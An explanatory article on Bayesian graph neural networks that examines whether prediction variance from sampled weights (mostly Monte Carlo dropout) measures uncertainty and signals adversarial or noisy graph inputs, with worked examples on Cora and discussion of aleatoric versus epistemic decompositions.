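# Bayesian graph neural networks: prediction variance as a measure of uncertainty and of robustness

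## Graph neural networks, random weights and the two questions about robustness

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network for graphs, which consist of nodes, such as people, atoms or scientific papers, and the edges that join them. For each node it computes a representation, which is a list of numbers, from the features of the node and its neighbours. The weights of a GNN are the numbers that training adjusts. An ordinary GNN has one fixed value for each weight, while a Bayesian GNN has a probability distribution over the weights. The Bayesian GNN makes many predictions for the same input, each time with weights drawn from that distribution. Its answer is the average of these predictions, and their spread around the average (the prediction variance) serves as a measure of uncertainty.

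Researchers have claimed that this procedure makes the averaged answer harder to disrupt, and that a large spread warns of noisy or manipulated inputs. The two claims often appear together. In *Bayesian graph convolutional neural networks for semi-supervised classification*, Zhang, Pal and colleagues (2018) suggested that their approach could represent uncertainty better and also resist noise and attacks better. *Bayesian Neighborhood Adaptation for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) also lists both robustness to adversarial perturbations and reliable uncertainty among the advantages of Bayesian methods on graphs. However, a model can be robust without giving reliable uncertainty, or the reverse.

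### Classifying papers in a citation network

Most experiments in this field concern node classification, in which a few nodes in a graph have labels and the task is to predict the rest. The usual small test case is Cora, a set of 2,708 machine-learning papers with 5,429 citation links between them. Each paper has 1,433 features, which record whether particular words occur in it, and belongs to one of seven topics. Grimal (2012) lists these as neural networks, rule learning, reinforcement learning, probabilistic methods, theory, genetic algorithms and case-based methods. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) follows the standard set-up, in which the network trains on only 20 labelled papers per topic, or 140 in all. During training, the network also has the words and citations of every paper, including those it will later classify.

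The citations help because papers tend to cite others on the same topic. This tendency of linked nodes to share a class goes by the name of homophily. The graph convolutional network (GCN), the model that Kipf and Welling introduced, exploits it with layers of the form

H′ = σ(A H W)

Here H is a table with one row per node. In the first layer, its rows are the raw word features. A is a square table with a row and a column for every node, and its entries are zero except on the diagonal and where an edge joins two nodes. Multiplying A by H replaces each node's row with a weighted sum of its own row and its neighbours' rows, a step known as message passing. W is a matrix of learned weights, the same for every node, that turns the mixed features into new ones. σ is a non-linear function, usually one that replaces negative numbers with zero, and H′ is the output, which becomes the next layer's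 input.

To build A from the list of links, Kipf and Welling first connect each node to itself so that its own features count. They then divide each entry by the square root of the product of the two nodes' link counts, which stops the sums from growing with the number of neighbours.

In a small example, three papers P, Q and R are all linked to one another, and the only features are the words "Bayesian" and "gene". P and Q contain only "Bayesian", so their rows are (1, 0), while R contains only "gene", so its row is (0, 1). Each paper has three links, counting the one to itself, so every entry of A is 1/√(3 × 3), or one third. P's new row is the average of the three rows, (0.67, 0.33), so it includes a contribution from R's word before any learned weight is applied.

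Kipf and Welling's network for Cora has two such layers, so the prediction for a paper depends on papers up to two links away. Instead of σ, the last layer uses a softmax, which turns a row of scores into class probabilities, positive numbers that add up to 1.

### From one set of weights to many

Suppose the trained network gives a Cora paper a probability of 0.6 for theory and 0.4 for neural networks. In a sense these probabilities express doubt, but only for the particular weights that training reached. The first weight matrix alone has 1,433 rows, and 140 labels cannot determine all of its entries. A second training run might fit the same labels equally well and give 0.9 for theory, and the single output of 0.6 does not show whether this would happen. The survey *Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) likewise notes that softmax output reflects only the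 total uncertainty of a prediction, not the uncertainty about the model, and that this results in false confidence when test data differ from training data.

The Bayesian remedy starts from a prior, p(W), a probability distribution over the weights before any training data come in. Bayes' rule combines it with the training data D to give the posterior:

p(W | D) = p(D | W) p(W) / p(D)

Weights that explain the training labels well gain probability and weights that explain them badly lose it. If the data leave many different settings about equally plausible, the posterior stays broad. To predict the class y of a node with input x (which on a graph means its surroundings as well as its own features), the model then averages over all possible weights, in proportion to their posterior probability:

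p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, W) p(W | D) dW

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a realistic network. In practice the model draws T sets of weights W₁, W₂ and so on from some approximation to the posterior, makes a prediction with each, and takes the ordinary average:

p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/T) Σₜ p(y | x, Wₜ)

The predictive mean is the average of the network's predictions over sampled weights. According to Wang and colleagues, most Bayesian GNNs get these samples from Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each pass. With any sampling method, the spread of the predictions can be no more accurate than the method's approximation of the posterior distribution over the weights.

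Comparing two papers shows the advantage of sampling weights over using a single network. Under five sampled sets of weights, the predicted probability that the first paper belongs to the theory class is 0.58, 0.61, 0.60, 0.62 and 0.59. For the second paper, it is 0.95, 0.20, 0.85, 0.30 and 0.70. The predictive mean is 0.60 for both, but only the second paper's predicted label depends on which weights are sampled.

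Some authors use the term "Bayesian GNN" more broadly. *Random-Set Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describes models that also place priors over the edges and so treat the graph itself as uncertain.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

The two papers above illustrate the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, which is used throughout the literature. More training data could reduce epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which model is right, but would not remove aleatoric uncertainty, which the model attributes to the data. *JUCAL* (2026) offers a useful test: someone who knew the true probability of every label given the input would have no epistemic uncertainty left, but would still face aleatoric uncertainty wherever classes overlap.

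For graphs, Stadler, Charpentier and colleagues (2021), in *Graph Posterior Network*, worked out what each should look like. A paper whose neighbours clearly belong to conflicting topics, half of them theory and half neural networks, should have high aleatoric uncertainty. The conflict is a fact about the paper's surroundings, and labelling more papers elsewhere will not make it go away. A paper whose vocabulary resembles nothing in the training set should have high epistemic uncertainty, because the training data do not settle how to treat it. (Stadler and colleagues want the aleatoric figure to rise here too, since a model that knows nothing should fall back on its prior.)

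The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is not clean. As *JUCAL* points out, "irreducible" uncertainty often shrinks if someone measures an additional feature. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) goes further and argues that the two terms cover many distinct quantities, some of them properties of a model's beliefs and others properties of the world. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification on Graph Learning* (Chen, Guo et al., 2024) counts wrong feature values and wrong labels as sources of aleatoric uncertainty, whereas disagreement between sampled weights is supposed to measure epistemic uncertainty. So it is not obvious, even in theory, that a noisy input should produce high variance.

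### What can go wrong in a graph

An image classifier has to cope with altered pixels, whereas a graph can have errors in its node features, its edges and the labels used in training. Edges are unusual because changing them can alter a node's prediction while the node's own content stays the same. If we add to the earlier example a fourth paper, S, which contains only the word "gene" and links only to P, the link counts change, and so do the entries of A. P's row goes from (0.67, 0.33) to (0.54, 0.64), so its leading word is now the wrong one even though P's text is unchanged.

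Errors in one part of the data can also cause errors in another. *Training Robust Graph Neural Networks by Modeling Noise Dependencies* (Yoon et al., 2025) gives the example of Bob, who sets up a fake profile on a social network. Other users connect to him because of it, which creates misleading edges, and those edges lead to wrong labels for the users' communities. The profile, edges and labels are then all unreliable, whereas methods that clean up one kind of noise usually assume that at least one other part of the data is clean.

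Whether the damage is random or deliberate matters a great deal. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning*, tested twelve graph-learning methods, including GCNs, under random damage. At the strongest settings, they added heavy Gaussian noise to the features or deleted half of the edges. Many ordinary GNNs stayed comparatively stable under both. Two methods that use only the graph's structure lost almost 10 percentage points of accuracy after the edge deletion. One of the newer pretrained models was more stable under feature noise than under edge deletion, and the opposite was true of another.

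Good results under random noise are very little evidence of robustness to deliberate attacks. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) picked target papers in a version of Cora and allowed two more changes per target than the target had links. A GCN trained on the clean graph classified 90% of the targets correctly. Linking the targets to randomly chosen papers from other topics reduced this to 61%. Their search algorithm, Nettack, reduced it to 1% by making, at each step, the change that most harms a simplified GCN. The random baseline was already somewhat hostile because it only linked papers across topics, so the gap between ordinary noise and an attack is probably wider still.

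Attacks also differ in their timing. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020) defines evasion as an attack on a trained, fixed model, and poisoning as an attack on the data before training. In a Bayesian model, evasion changes the input x but not the posterior, while poisoning changes the training data D and therefore the posterior, so every sampled set of weights comes from a distribution fitted to corrupted data. Zügner and colleagues point out that the two overlap on graphs like Cora, because the test papers' features and links are already part of the training input. An attacker who alters them before training has poisoned the model too. The 1% figure comes from this harder setting, in which they retrained the GCN on the altered graph.

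Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* that certified robustness to poisoning is largely underexplored. Certified robustness means a proof that no attack within a given limit can change the prediction. The best method for images splits the training data into parts and trains a model on each, but it fails on common graph datasets because they have too few labels and edges to divide.

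### The two questions

One question about robustness is whether averaging over weights keeps predictions correct under perturbation. This concerns the predictive mean, and the natural measure is robust accuracy, which is accuracy on inputs perturbed within a stated limit.

A separate question is whether variance rises on the inputs where predictions have become wrong. Accuracy does not measure this. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) made the same distinction for image classifiers, testing label prediction under the predictive mean separately from the detection of attacked images. Their measurements are about images, but the distinction applies equally to graphs.

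Answering yes to one question doesn't settle the other. A model that still classifies 95% of nodes correctly after an attack is robust by any ordinary standard. But if all the sampled weights produce the same wrong topic for each of the remaining 5%, the variance doesn't show which nodes those are. Another model could get half of the attacked nodes wrong and show high variance on exactly those nodes, so its variance would identify the errors even though it classified poorly.

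Variance can stay low on a wrong answer because all the sampled weights are applied to the same damaged input. A simplified version of the example of P and its false link to S has only two topics and a single layer, which scores "probabilistic methods" by multiplying the gap between P's two numbers by a weight. With sampled weights of 3, 6 and 9, the correct topic gets probabilities of 73%, 88% and 95% before the attack, and 42%, 35% and 28% after it. All three predictions have switched to the wrong topic, and the range between them has shrunk from 22 points to 14. This toy case shows that variance need not rise under attack, but not that it usually falls, since real networks have far more weights and more ways to disagree. Bickford Smith and colleagues point out more generally that a model's uncertainty describes its own beliefs, which are not guaranteed to match reality.

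Most studies judge a warning signal by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that it ranks a random abnormal case above a random normal one. Chance gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. For example, if two wrong predictions have variances of 0.08 and 0.03, and three correct ones have 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05, there are six pairs of a wrong and a correct prediction. The wrong one has the higher variance in five of them, so the AUROC is 83%.

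AUROC measures only the ranking, so it does not show how many predictions were wrong. Its value also depends on what the experimenter counts as abnormal, which could be a wrong prediction, an attacked node, or an out-of-distribution (OOD) node, whose features or class differ from those seen in training. A high AUROC for detecting OOD nodes does not answer the second question, since the model may classify an unusual-looking paper correctly and an ordinary-looking one incorrectly.

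## From repeated predictions to measures of uncertainty

Sampling the weights of a Bayesian GNN 50 times gives 50 lists of class probabilities for every node. Researchers summarize these in a few numbers per node, usually the total uncertainty and its aleatoric and epistemic parts. The formulas use only the predictions, so they are the same whether the samples come from Monte Carlo dropout, a distribution fitted to the weights, or separately trained networks.

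### The law of total variance

Let Y be 1 if a node belongs to a particular class, say "theory", and 0 if it doesn't, and let p_w be the probability that Y = 1 under sampled weights w. Given w, the variance of Y is p_w(1 − p_w), which is zero when p_w is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when p_w is 0.5.

After averaging over the weights, the probability of the class is the predictive mean, p̄, so the total variance of the label is p̄(1 − p̄). Writing E for an average over sampled weights, two short identities connect this total to the individual predictions:

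E[p_w(1 − p_w)] = p̄ − E[p_w²]

Var(p_w) = E[p_w²] − p̄²

Adding them cancels E[p_w²] and leaves p̄ − p̄², which is the total:

p̄(1 − p̄) = E[p_w(1 − p_w)] + Var(p_w)

This is the law of total variance for a yes-or-no label. The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, the uncertainty that would remain on average if we knew which sampled weights were right. The second is the epistemic part, which equals the prediction variance.

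To cover K classes, Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, apply the law to each class in turn and add up the results:

1 − Σ_c p̄_c² = Σ_c E[p_w,c(1 − p_w,c)] + Σ_c Var(p_w,c)

With two classes, both have the same variance, so the sum is twice the one-class figure. Sums reported in one paper are therefore not on the same scale as variances reported in another for the predicted class alone. Sale and colleagues also recommend looking at the classes separately when some errors are more serious than others. For example, a doctor may care most about the uncertainty over one disease subtype because only that subtype needs an expensive treatment.

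### Entropy and mutual information

The more common version of the split uses entropy, H(p) = −Σ_c p_c log p_c. Entropy is zero for a certain prediction and highest when all classes are equally probable. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the maximum for two classes is log 2, or 0.69 nats. With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit, and the same maximum is 1 bit. The split has the same shape as before:

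H(p̄) = E[H(p_w)] + I

The average entropy of the sampled predictions is the aleatoric part. The remainder, I, is the mutual information between the label and the weights, which is how much we would expect to learn about which weights are right from seeing the true label. According to Wang and colleagues, researchers working on graphs use both mutual information and the variance of sampled outputs to measure uncertainty about the model, and have not settled on one.

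The two are close relatives. Expanding the entropy around the predictive mean gives, for small disagreements,

I ≈ ½ Σ_c Var(p_w,c) / p̄_c

*Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) uses a Taylor expansion of this kind to explain why variance approximates mutual information in practice, and to divide mutual information among the classes. The two measures differ because of the division by p̄_c, which gives the same disagreement more weight when a class is improbable. Predictions of 0.45 and 0.55 have a variance of 0.0025 and a mutual information of 0.005 nats. Predictions of 0.85 and 0.95 have the same variance, but their mutual information is 0.014 nats, almost three times as much.

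*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* derives both variance and entropy from the loss that a user wants to minimize, so neither is the correct measure in general. Squared error gives variance, and logarithmic loss, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes, gives entropy.

### Three nodes with four predictions each

Suppose there are only two classes, "theory" and everything else, and the network predicts the probability of "theory" four times for each of three nodes. The variances below are for the "theory" class only.

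| Node | Predictions | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.95, 0.05, 0.95, 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.0475 | 0.2025 | 0.49 |
| C | 0.99, 0.98, 0.99, 0.98 | 0.014775 | 0.01475 | 0.000025 | 0.0009 |

Every sampled set of weights gives node A even odds. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) describes a similar case, a weather forecaster who is very certain that the chance of rain is 50%. Node B has the same predictive mean and therefore the same total uncertainty, but 81% of it is epistemic, because each set of weights gives a confident prediction and half of these predictions contradict the other half.

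All four predictions for node C are wrong, because its label is not "theory", even though it looks like the safest of the three nodes. The total uncertainty of 0.015 is the squared error to expect if labels really followed the model's own probabilities. The actual squared error is 0.985², or 0.97, which is about 66 times as large. Agreement among the samples does not show that they are correct, and drawing more samples from the same distribution would only confirm the tiny variance.

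Rearranging the formulas cannot fix this, because they do not contain the true label. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) derives the variance and entropy measures from a single decomposition, whose three terms are disagreement, average entropy and external grounding. External grounding is the discrepancy between the model and reality. It is large for node C, but computing it generally requires knowing the truth, which nobody does for an unlabelled node.

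### How many predictions the estimate needs

The variances in the table are exact if the four predictions are the whole distribution, but in practice they are a small sample from it. The usual correction divides the sum of squared deviations by T − 1 instead of T, where T is the number of predictions. For node B this gives a variance of 0.27, which is more than the total variance of 0.25, so the parts no longer sum to the total. For a finite sample, the law of total variance holds exactly only with the uncorrected variance, which is somewhat too low on average.

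If the predictions are roughly Gaussian (bell-shaped), the variance estimated from T of them has a relative standard error of √(2/(T − 1)), which is about 47% with 10 predictions, 20% with 50 and 14% with 100. Reducing it to 5% would take about 800. Ten predictions are therefore far too few to rank a node with a true variance of 0.010 against one with 0.013, although they are more than enough to distinguish node B from node C.

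Class probabilities are often far from Gaussian, which can make the error worse. If one in 20 sets of weights gives a different class from the rest, there is a 60% chance that ten predictions all give the same class, and the estimated variance would then be close to zero. The chance of missing the disagreement falls to 8% with 50 predictions and to 0.6% with 100.

Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) note in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* that the ordinary estimate of mutual information is too low on average when there are few samples. The estimate also cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of samples. For Cora, which has seven topics, five networks can therefore give at most log 5, or 1.61 nats, while the limit with many networks is log 7, or 1.95 nats.

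A less obvious restriction affects confident predictions. If all four predictions for a node are completely certain, the mutual information is zero when they agree and 0.56 nats when one differs from the rest. Any value in between requires at least one prediction that is less than certain, which adds to the aleatoric part. With N samples, Christensen and colleagues find that the two parts constrain each other in this way when the aleatoric part is below (log 2)/N. They prove the shape of the boundary for two classes; for more classes it remains a conjecture that their simulations support. Node C is in this region, since its average entropy is 0.077 nats and the limit for four samples is 0.173.

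They also trained image classifiers of increasing size, from about 4 million to 41 million parameters. The epistemic share of total uncertainty fell to around 20% for the largest, even though those models were better at recognising unfamiliar images. Adding networks to the ensemble raised the share again. A low epistemic share can therefore come partly from confident networks and few samples.

### Do the two terms deserve their names?

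Critics accept the algebra but dispute whether the two terms measure what "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are supposed to mean. The best-known critique, *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022), lists properties that a sensible measure ought to have and shows that mutual information lacks several of them.

One such property is that epistemic uncertainty should be highest under complete ignorance, which statisticians often represent by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. The mutual information is then only 0.28 bits, and the remaining 0.72 bits count as aleatoric. Mutual information reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the class probability is either exactly 0 or exactly 1, with even odds, although someone in that position already knows that the outcome is fixed. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information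 measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance.

Switching to variance doesn't remove this objection, since the variance is lower under complete ignorance (0.083) than in the either-or case (0.25). Sale and colleagues' theorem leaves this property out of the list that epistemic variance satisfies, though they add that the requirement is controversial among statisticians. Variance does remove the dependence on location. Moving all predictions up or down by the same amount doesn't change the variance, but it does change the mutual information in the example of 0.45 and 0.55. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) adopts the variance split for reasons like this.

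Variance and mutual information seem to differ little in practice. Sale and colleagues trained ensembles of five networks on pictures of clothing and tested how well each measure of epistemic uncertainty could be used to identify handwritten digits as unfamiliar. Variance had an AUROC of 88.2% and mutual information 89.5%. For networks trained on photographs of animals and vehicles and tested on house numbers, the figures were 76.1% and 76.0%.

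Another of Wimmer and colleagues' objections applies to both versions. The aleatoric term is an average over the model's current predictions, so any error in those predictions carries over into it. If it measured a property of the data, it should not shrink steadily as the training set grows, but it did shrink in three of the four combinations of image dataset and method that they tried. When they made image data noisier by reducing the resolution, eventually to 3 × 3 pixels, the aleatoric estimate rose, as it should. The epistemic estimate stayed low and almost constant even where accuracy had collapsed, except for one method on one dataset. These results are for images, but they fit the suspicion that noise need not produce high variance.

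Wimmer and colleagues also doubt that total uncertainty is the sum of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Before any training, an ideal measure would put both total and epistemic uncertainty at their maximum. If the two are on the same scale, subtracting epistemic from total uncertainty gives an aleatoric uncertainty of zero, even for a label as random as a coin flip. The difference is then at best a lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty.

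In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) disputes the definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. In Young's example, inputs of the first kind have labels that are independent coin flips, while inputs of the second kind all share one label, set by a single hidden coin toss. The model is trained only on the first kind and must predict a label of the second. The mutual information is log 2, the highest possible value, and the aleatoric part is zero. Even a million more training examples of the first kind would give no information about the hidden toss, although one label of the second kind would reveal its result.

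So the standard measure and the standard definition contradict each other. One can reply that "reducible" means reducible by some data, but then, as Young points out, one must specify which data. This is a realistic concern on a graph in which whole regions have no labels, because more labels from the regions that already have them may leave the variance in the unlabeled regions unchanged.

Young also shows that the disagreement within an ensemble can differ from the true mutual information. If training brings every network to the same best average answer, they all predict 0.5 for the hidden toss and do not disagree, although the true mutual information is still log 2. If the networks instead fit the training data exactly and can differ elsewhere, then by Young's formula the variance of their predictions is proportional to the square of the scale that the experimenter chooses for the random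 starting weights.

Some responses to these problems try to repair the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, while others abandon it. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* on ICLR Blogposts argues that popular definitions of the two terms directly contradict each other, and prefers a spectrum of uncertainties suited to particular tasks. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* treats mutual information as an estimate of how much uncertainty further data would remove in the long run. This estimate relies on the model to simulate data it has not yet seen, so it can be poor, especially with little training data. It may therefore be poor for a network trained on 140 labels. A 2026 reply by Sale and others, which Alamri and colleagues quote, defends the distinction and blames its apparent failures on "flaws of particular mathematical frameworks".

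Most of these objections do not affect a more modest reading of Var(p_w) as the disagreement among the sampled predictions. Whether that disagreement indicates errors or attacks is an empirical question, which a better definition of "epistemic" would not settle.

### Estimates that rise and fall together

On real data, the aleatoric and epistemic parts rarely vary as freely as nodes A and B suggest. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested 19 uncertainty methods on image classification. Twelve of these produced a spread of predictions that the entropy formula could split. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve, where 1 would mean that both put the images in the same order. On the smaller CIFAR-10 dataset, the correlation was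 0.93 or above for eleven of the twelve.

Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data, which makes them more uncertain in both senses. Using a related decomposition, Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45, and they attribute the rest to the formulas.

The way the network converts scores into probabilities probably contributes. With two classes, it computes a score z and converts it into a probability p between 0 and 1. A small spread in z then produces a variance of about [p(1 − p)]² Var(z) in the probability, so the same spread gives about 28 times as much variance at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.95. The aleatoric part also depends on p(1 − p), so if z varies equally for all nodes, both parts rank the nodes in the same order. A node may therefore have low prediction variance mainly because its predicted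 probability is close to 0 or 1.

The entanglement is not inevitable, however. *Not Just How Much, But Where* reports a correlation of 0.985 between its epistemic estimate and aleatoric uncertainty for a pretrained network, but only 0.312 for one trained from scratch. Mucsányi and colleagues obtained a correlation of 0.15 by replacing the decomposition with two unrelated scores. One measured an image's distance from the training data, and the other was the ordinary output of a single network.

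*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) takes a similar approach and reports a clean separation between the two kinds of uncertainty. It measures epistemic uncertainty by the variance of an ensemble, and a separate part of the model learns the ambiguity of the data. The ensemble variance tracked the model's errors, and the learned ambiguity tracked disagreement between human annotators where annotations were available for training. This result supports using separate estimators, but it gives little support for using a formula to split the uncertainty in a single set of predictions.

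### Credal sets and the probly package

Another response to the complaint about ignorance is to use a credal set instead of averaging the predictions. A credal set is a set of probability distributions that are all considered plausible, with none weighted above another. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (2026) describes how to build one from the predictions of a finite number of models and all weighted averages of those predictions. With two classes, the set is the interval from the lowest to the highest predicted probability of one class.

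*Credal Graph Neural Networks* (Tolloso and Bacciu, 2025) applies the idea to graphs by training a GNN to output a probability interval for each class directly. Among the distributions these intervals allow, the highest entropy is the total uncertainty, the lowest is the aleatoric part, and the difference is the epistemic part. When every interval runs from 0 to 1, the epistemic part is at its maximum and the aleatoric part is zero, which is what Wimmer and colleagues wanted for complete ignorance.

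For the three nodes above, this measure gives an epistemic uncertainty of 0 for A, 0.49 nats for B and 0.04 nats for C, so C still looks safe. The measure is also sensitive to outliers when the interval comes from sampled predictions. If three of node B's predictions were 0.95 and only one were 0.05, the interval and the credal score would stay the same, but the variance would fall from 0.20 to 0.15.

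On graphs, the names of the two parts do not reliably indicate which one is useful. In Tolloso and Bacciu's tests, the epistemic score of their main model detected nodes from unfamiliar classes better on two smaller graphs, and the aleatoric score did so on two larger ones. For an ordinary ensemble on one of the smaller graphs, the aleatoric score had an AUROC of 74% and the epistemic score had 30%, so the epistemic score tended to be lower for unfamiliar nodes than for familiar ones.

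*probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) puts most of these measures into one Python package. The package converts an existing model into one that produces samples, credal sets or sets of candidate labels, then computes entropy-based, variance-based or distance-based scores from them. It can handle GNNs, but its largest comparisons use ImageNet. In these, Bayesian-style and credal methods were both among the best at detecting unfamiliar images and clearly beat a single ordinary network. The single network was highly competitive at withholding the predictions most likely to be wrong, though some methods of both types beat it. Hofman and colleagues suggest that, for this task, the way an ensemble is built matters more than the mathematical form of its uncertainty.

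## Monte Carlo dropout on graphs

Monte Carlo dropout, the usual sampling method in Bayesian GNNs, is based on dropout, a training technique that predates its Bayesian interpretation. At each training step, dropout randomly sets some of the numbers inside a network to zero, which stops the network from depending too heavily on any one of them. The drop rate p is the probability that a number is set to zero. Most implementations also divide the surviving numbers by 1 − p to keep each number's expected value the same.

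Standard practice is to switch dropout off after training and make a single prediction. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on:

1. Train the GNN with dropout.
2. Draw a random mask, which fixes the numbers to set to zero, and run the graph through the network.
3. Repeat step 2 with fresh masks until there are T predictions for every node.
4. Average the T predictions and calculate their variance or another measure of spread.

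Monte Carlo dropout doesn't change training, so it works on any network already trained with dropout. According to *Variational Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025), it is popular on graphs because of this convenience, even though its uncertainty estimates are the worst among Bayesian neural networks.

The user still has to choose the number of passes, T, and where to apply dropout. *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation for ACORN* (2025) applied dropout only in the message-passing parts of a GNN that scores graph edges to help reconstruct particle tracks, and ran 100 passes per graph. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025), which compared uncertainty methods on two-class problems without graphs, used 200 passes and found no significant difference with 50 or 500.

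### The Bayesian argument

In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) show that dropout can be interpreted as sampling from an approximate posterior over weights. They start from a deep Gaussian process, a Bayesian model that puts a probability distribution over functions, and write it as a neural network with random weight matrices. They then approximate its posterior with a simpler distribution, q. Drawing weights from q means taking a learned matrix for each layer and setting each of its columns to zero with probability p. Dropping a unit has the same effect, because the weights that multiply a zero input make no difference.

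The learned matrices should minimize the KL divergence between q and the posterior, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. This is a case of variational inference, and it is equivalent to minimizing the training loss under random masks plus a penalty for departing from the prior. With one random mask per training example and a Gaussian prior, this objective is approximately the usual dropout loss with weight decay, a penalty on the sum of squared weights. Ordinary dropout training therefore already fits q.

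The argument assumes dropout before every layer of weights. A GNN with dropout in only some layers treats the remaining weights as known exactly. The argument also requires the weight decay to be set from the prior, the noise level and the number of training examples, but people usually tune it for accuracy.

A more technical difficulty is that the KL divergence between q and a Gaussian prior is infinite, because q gives probability p to a weight of exactly zero and the prior gives it zero probability. The original workaround replaces the exact values with very narrow Gaussians. *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's thesis, shows that this makes the approximation to the model's likelihood very loose, and proposes a prior over the finite set of numbers that a computer can store.

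Even when these conditions hold, q is only the best approximation to the posterior within a restricted family, in which each weight is either zero or its learned value and whole columns of weights are set to zero together. The argument does not guarantee that this approximation is good.

Gal and Ghahramani's demonstration used about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide. For a date far outside the training data, a network with dropout switched off confidently predicted a nonsensical value. With dropout on, the average prediction was still nonsensical, but the individual predictions varied widely. People want this variation because it shows that the prediction is unreliable, even though it doesn't make the prediction better.

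### The variance of one linear unit

A single unit that multiplies its inputs xᵢ by weights wᵢ and adds the results is simple enough to solve exactly. With dropout on the inputs, its output is

z = Σᵢ wᵢ xᵢ mᵢ / (1 − p)

where mᵢ is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise. The average of mᵢ is 1 − p, so the average of z is Σᵢ wᵢ xᵢ, the same as without dropout. The variance of mᵢ is p(1 − p), and dividing mᵢ by 1 − p divides its variance by (1 − p)², which leaves p/(1 − p). The masks are independent, so the variances add up:

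Var(z) = p/(1 − p) × Σᵢ wᵢ² xᵢ²

Suppose the weights are 2 and −1, both inputs are 1, and the drop rate p is 0.5. The four equally likely masks give outputs of 2 (both inputs survive), 4 (only the first), −2 (only the second) and 0 (neither). Their mean is 1 and their variance is 5. Lowering p to 0.2 leaves the mean at 1 but reduces the variance to 1.25.

Because the inputs appear squared, doubling them quadruples the variance. This probably explains why Gal and Ghahramani also saw the spread keep growing away from the data in networks whose non-linearity lets large values through, but stay bounded in those whose non-linearity caps every value at 1.

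### The fixed-rate objection

The number of training examples does not appear in the formula. It can affect the variance only through the learned weights, whereas a real posterior narrows as evidence accumulates. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) proved in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the dropout variance need not shrink with more data. Copying the training set many times does not change the average loss for any setting of the weights, so training has the same optimum and dropout gives the same spread. They call the example "somewhat contrived", but it matters for reinforcement learning agents that must stop exploring once they have seen enough.

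The linear regression formulas in *Deep Insights* allow a direct comparison between the exact posterior variance and the variance under dropout. Suppose a model has one weight with a standard normal prior, the input is always 1, and the observations average 2 with a noise variance of 1. The exact posterior variance falls from 0.1 after 9 observations to 0.01 after 99. With a dropout rate of 0.5, the variance rises from 0.81 to 0.98, because the prior pulls the weight towards zero less strongly as data accumulate. A single weight is an extreme case, since no other weight can compensate when dropout removes it.

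The same formulas show that dropout can give too low a variance for unfamiliar inputs. If a feature is always zero in training, the exact variance of its weight stays at the prior value of 1, as it should without evidence. The dropout solution sets that weight to zero, so dropping it changes nothing and the variance is zero. A Cora paper with many words that never occur near a labelled paper could therefore get a low variance. The effect is presumably weaker in a real GNN, whose weights start from random values and may not shrink to zero.

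In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) had already proposed a remedy for the fixed dropout rate p, which they call a "degeneracy". With p fixed, a network can reduce its epistemic uncertainty only by shrinking weights it needs for prediction, so they learn p along with the weights. Part of the training objective pushes p towards 0.5, more strongly in large layers, and the data push it towards zero as examples accumulate. A mask of zeros and ones gives no gradient with respect to p, so during training they use mask values between 0 and 1, mostly close to 0 or 1.

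They tested this on points scattered around a straight line. As the training set grew from 10 points to 10,000, the learned rates fell from nearly 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.4, and the epistemic uncertainty fell too. The factor p/(1 − p) fell from nearly 1 to between 0.25 and 0.67, a modest reduction for a thousand times as much data. *Deep Insights* proves that in linear regression the best rate reaches zero with unlimited data, but Osband and colleagues object that nothing guarantees how fast the approximation improves or how close it gets.

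Learning the dropout rate can also select a poor rate. In one experiment in *Deep Insights*, the training objective was better with a rate of 0.5 than with no dropout, although the network without dropout had a higher likelihood on test data. When the assumed noise level was lower, the objective and the test likelihood ranked the two networks in the same order.

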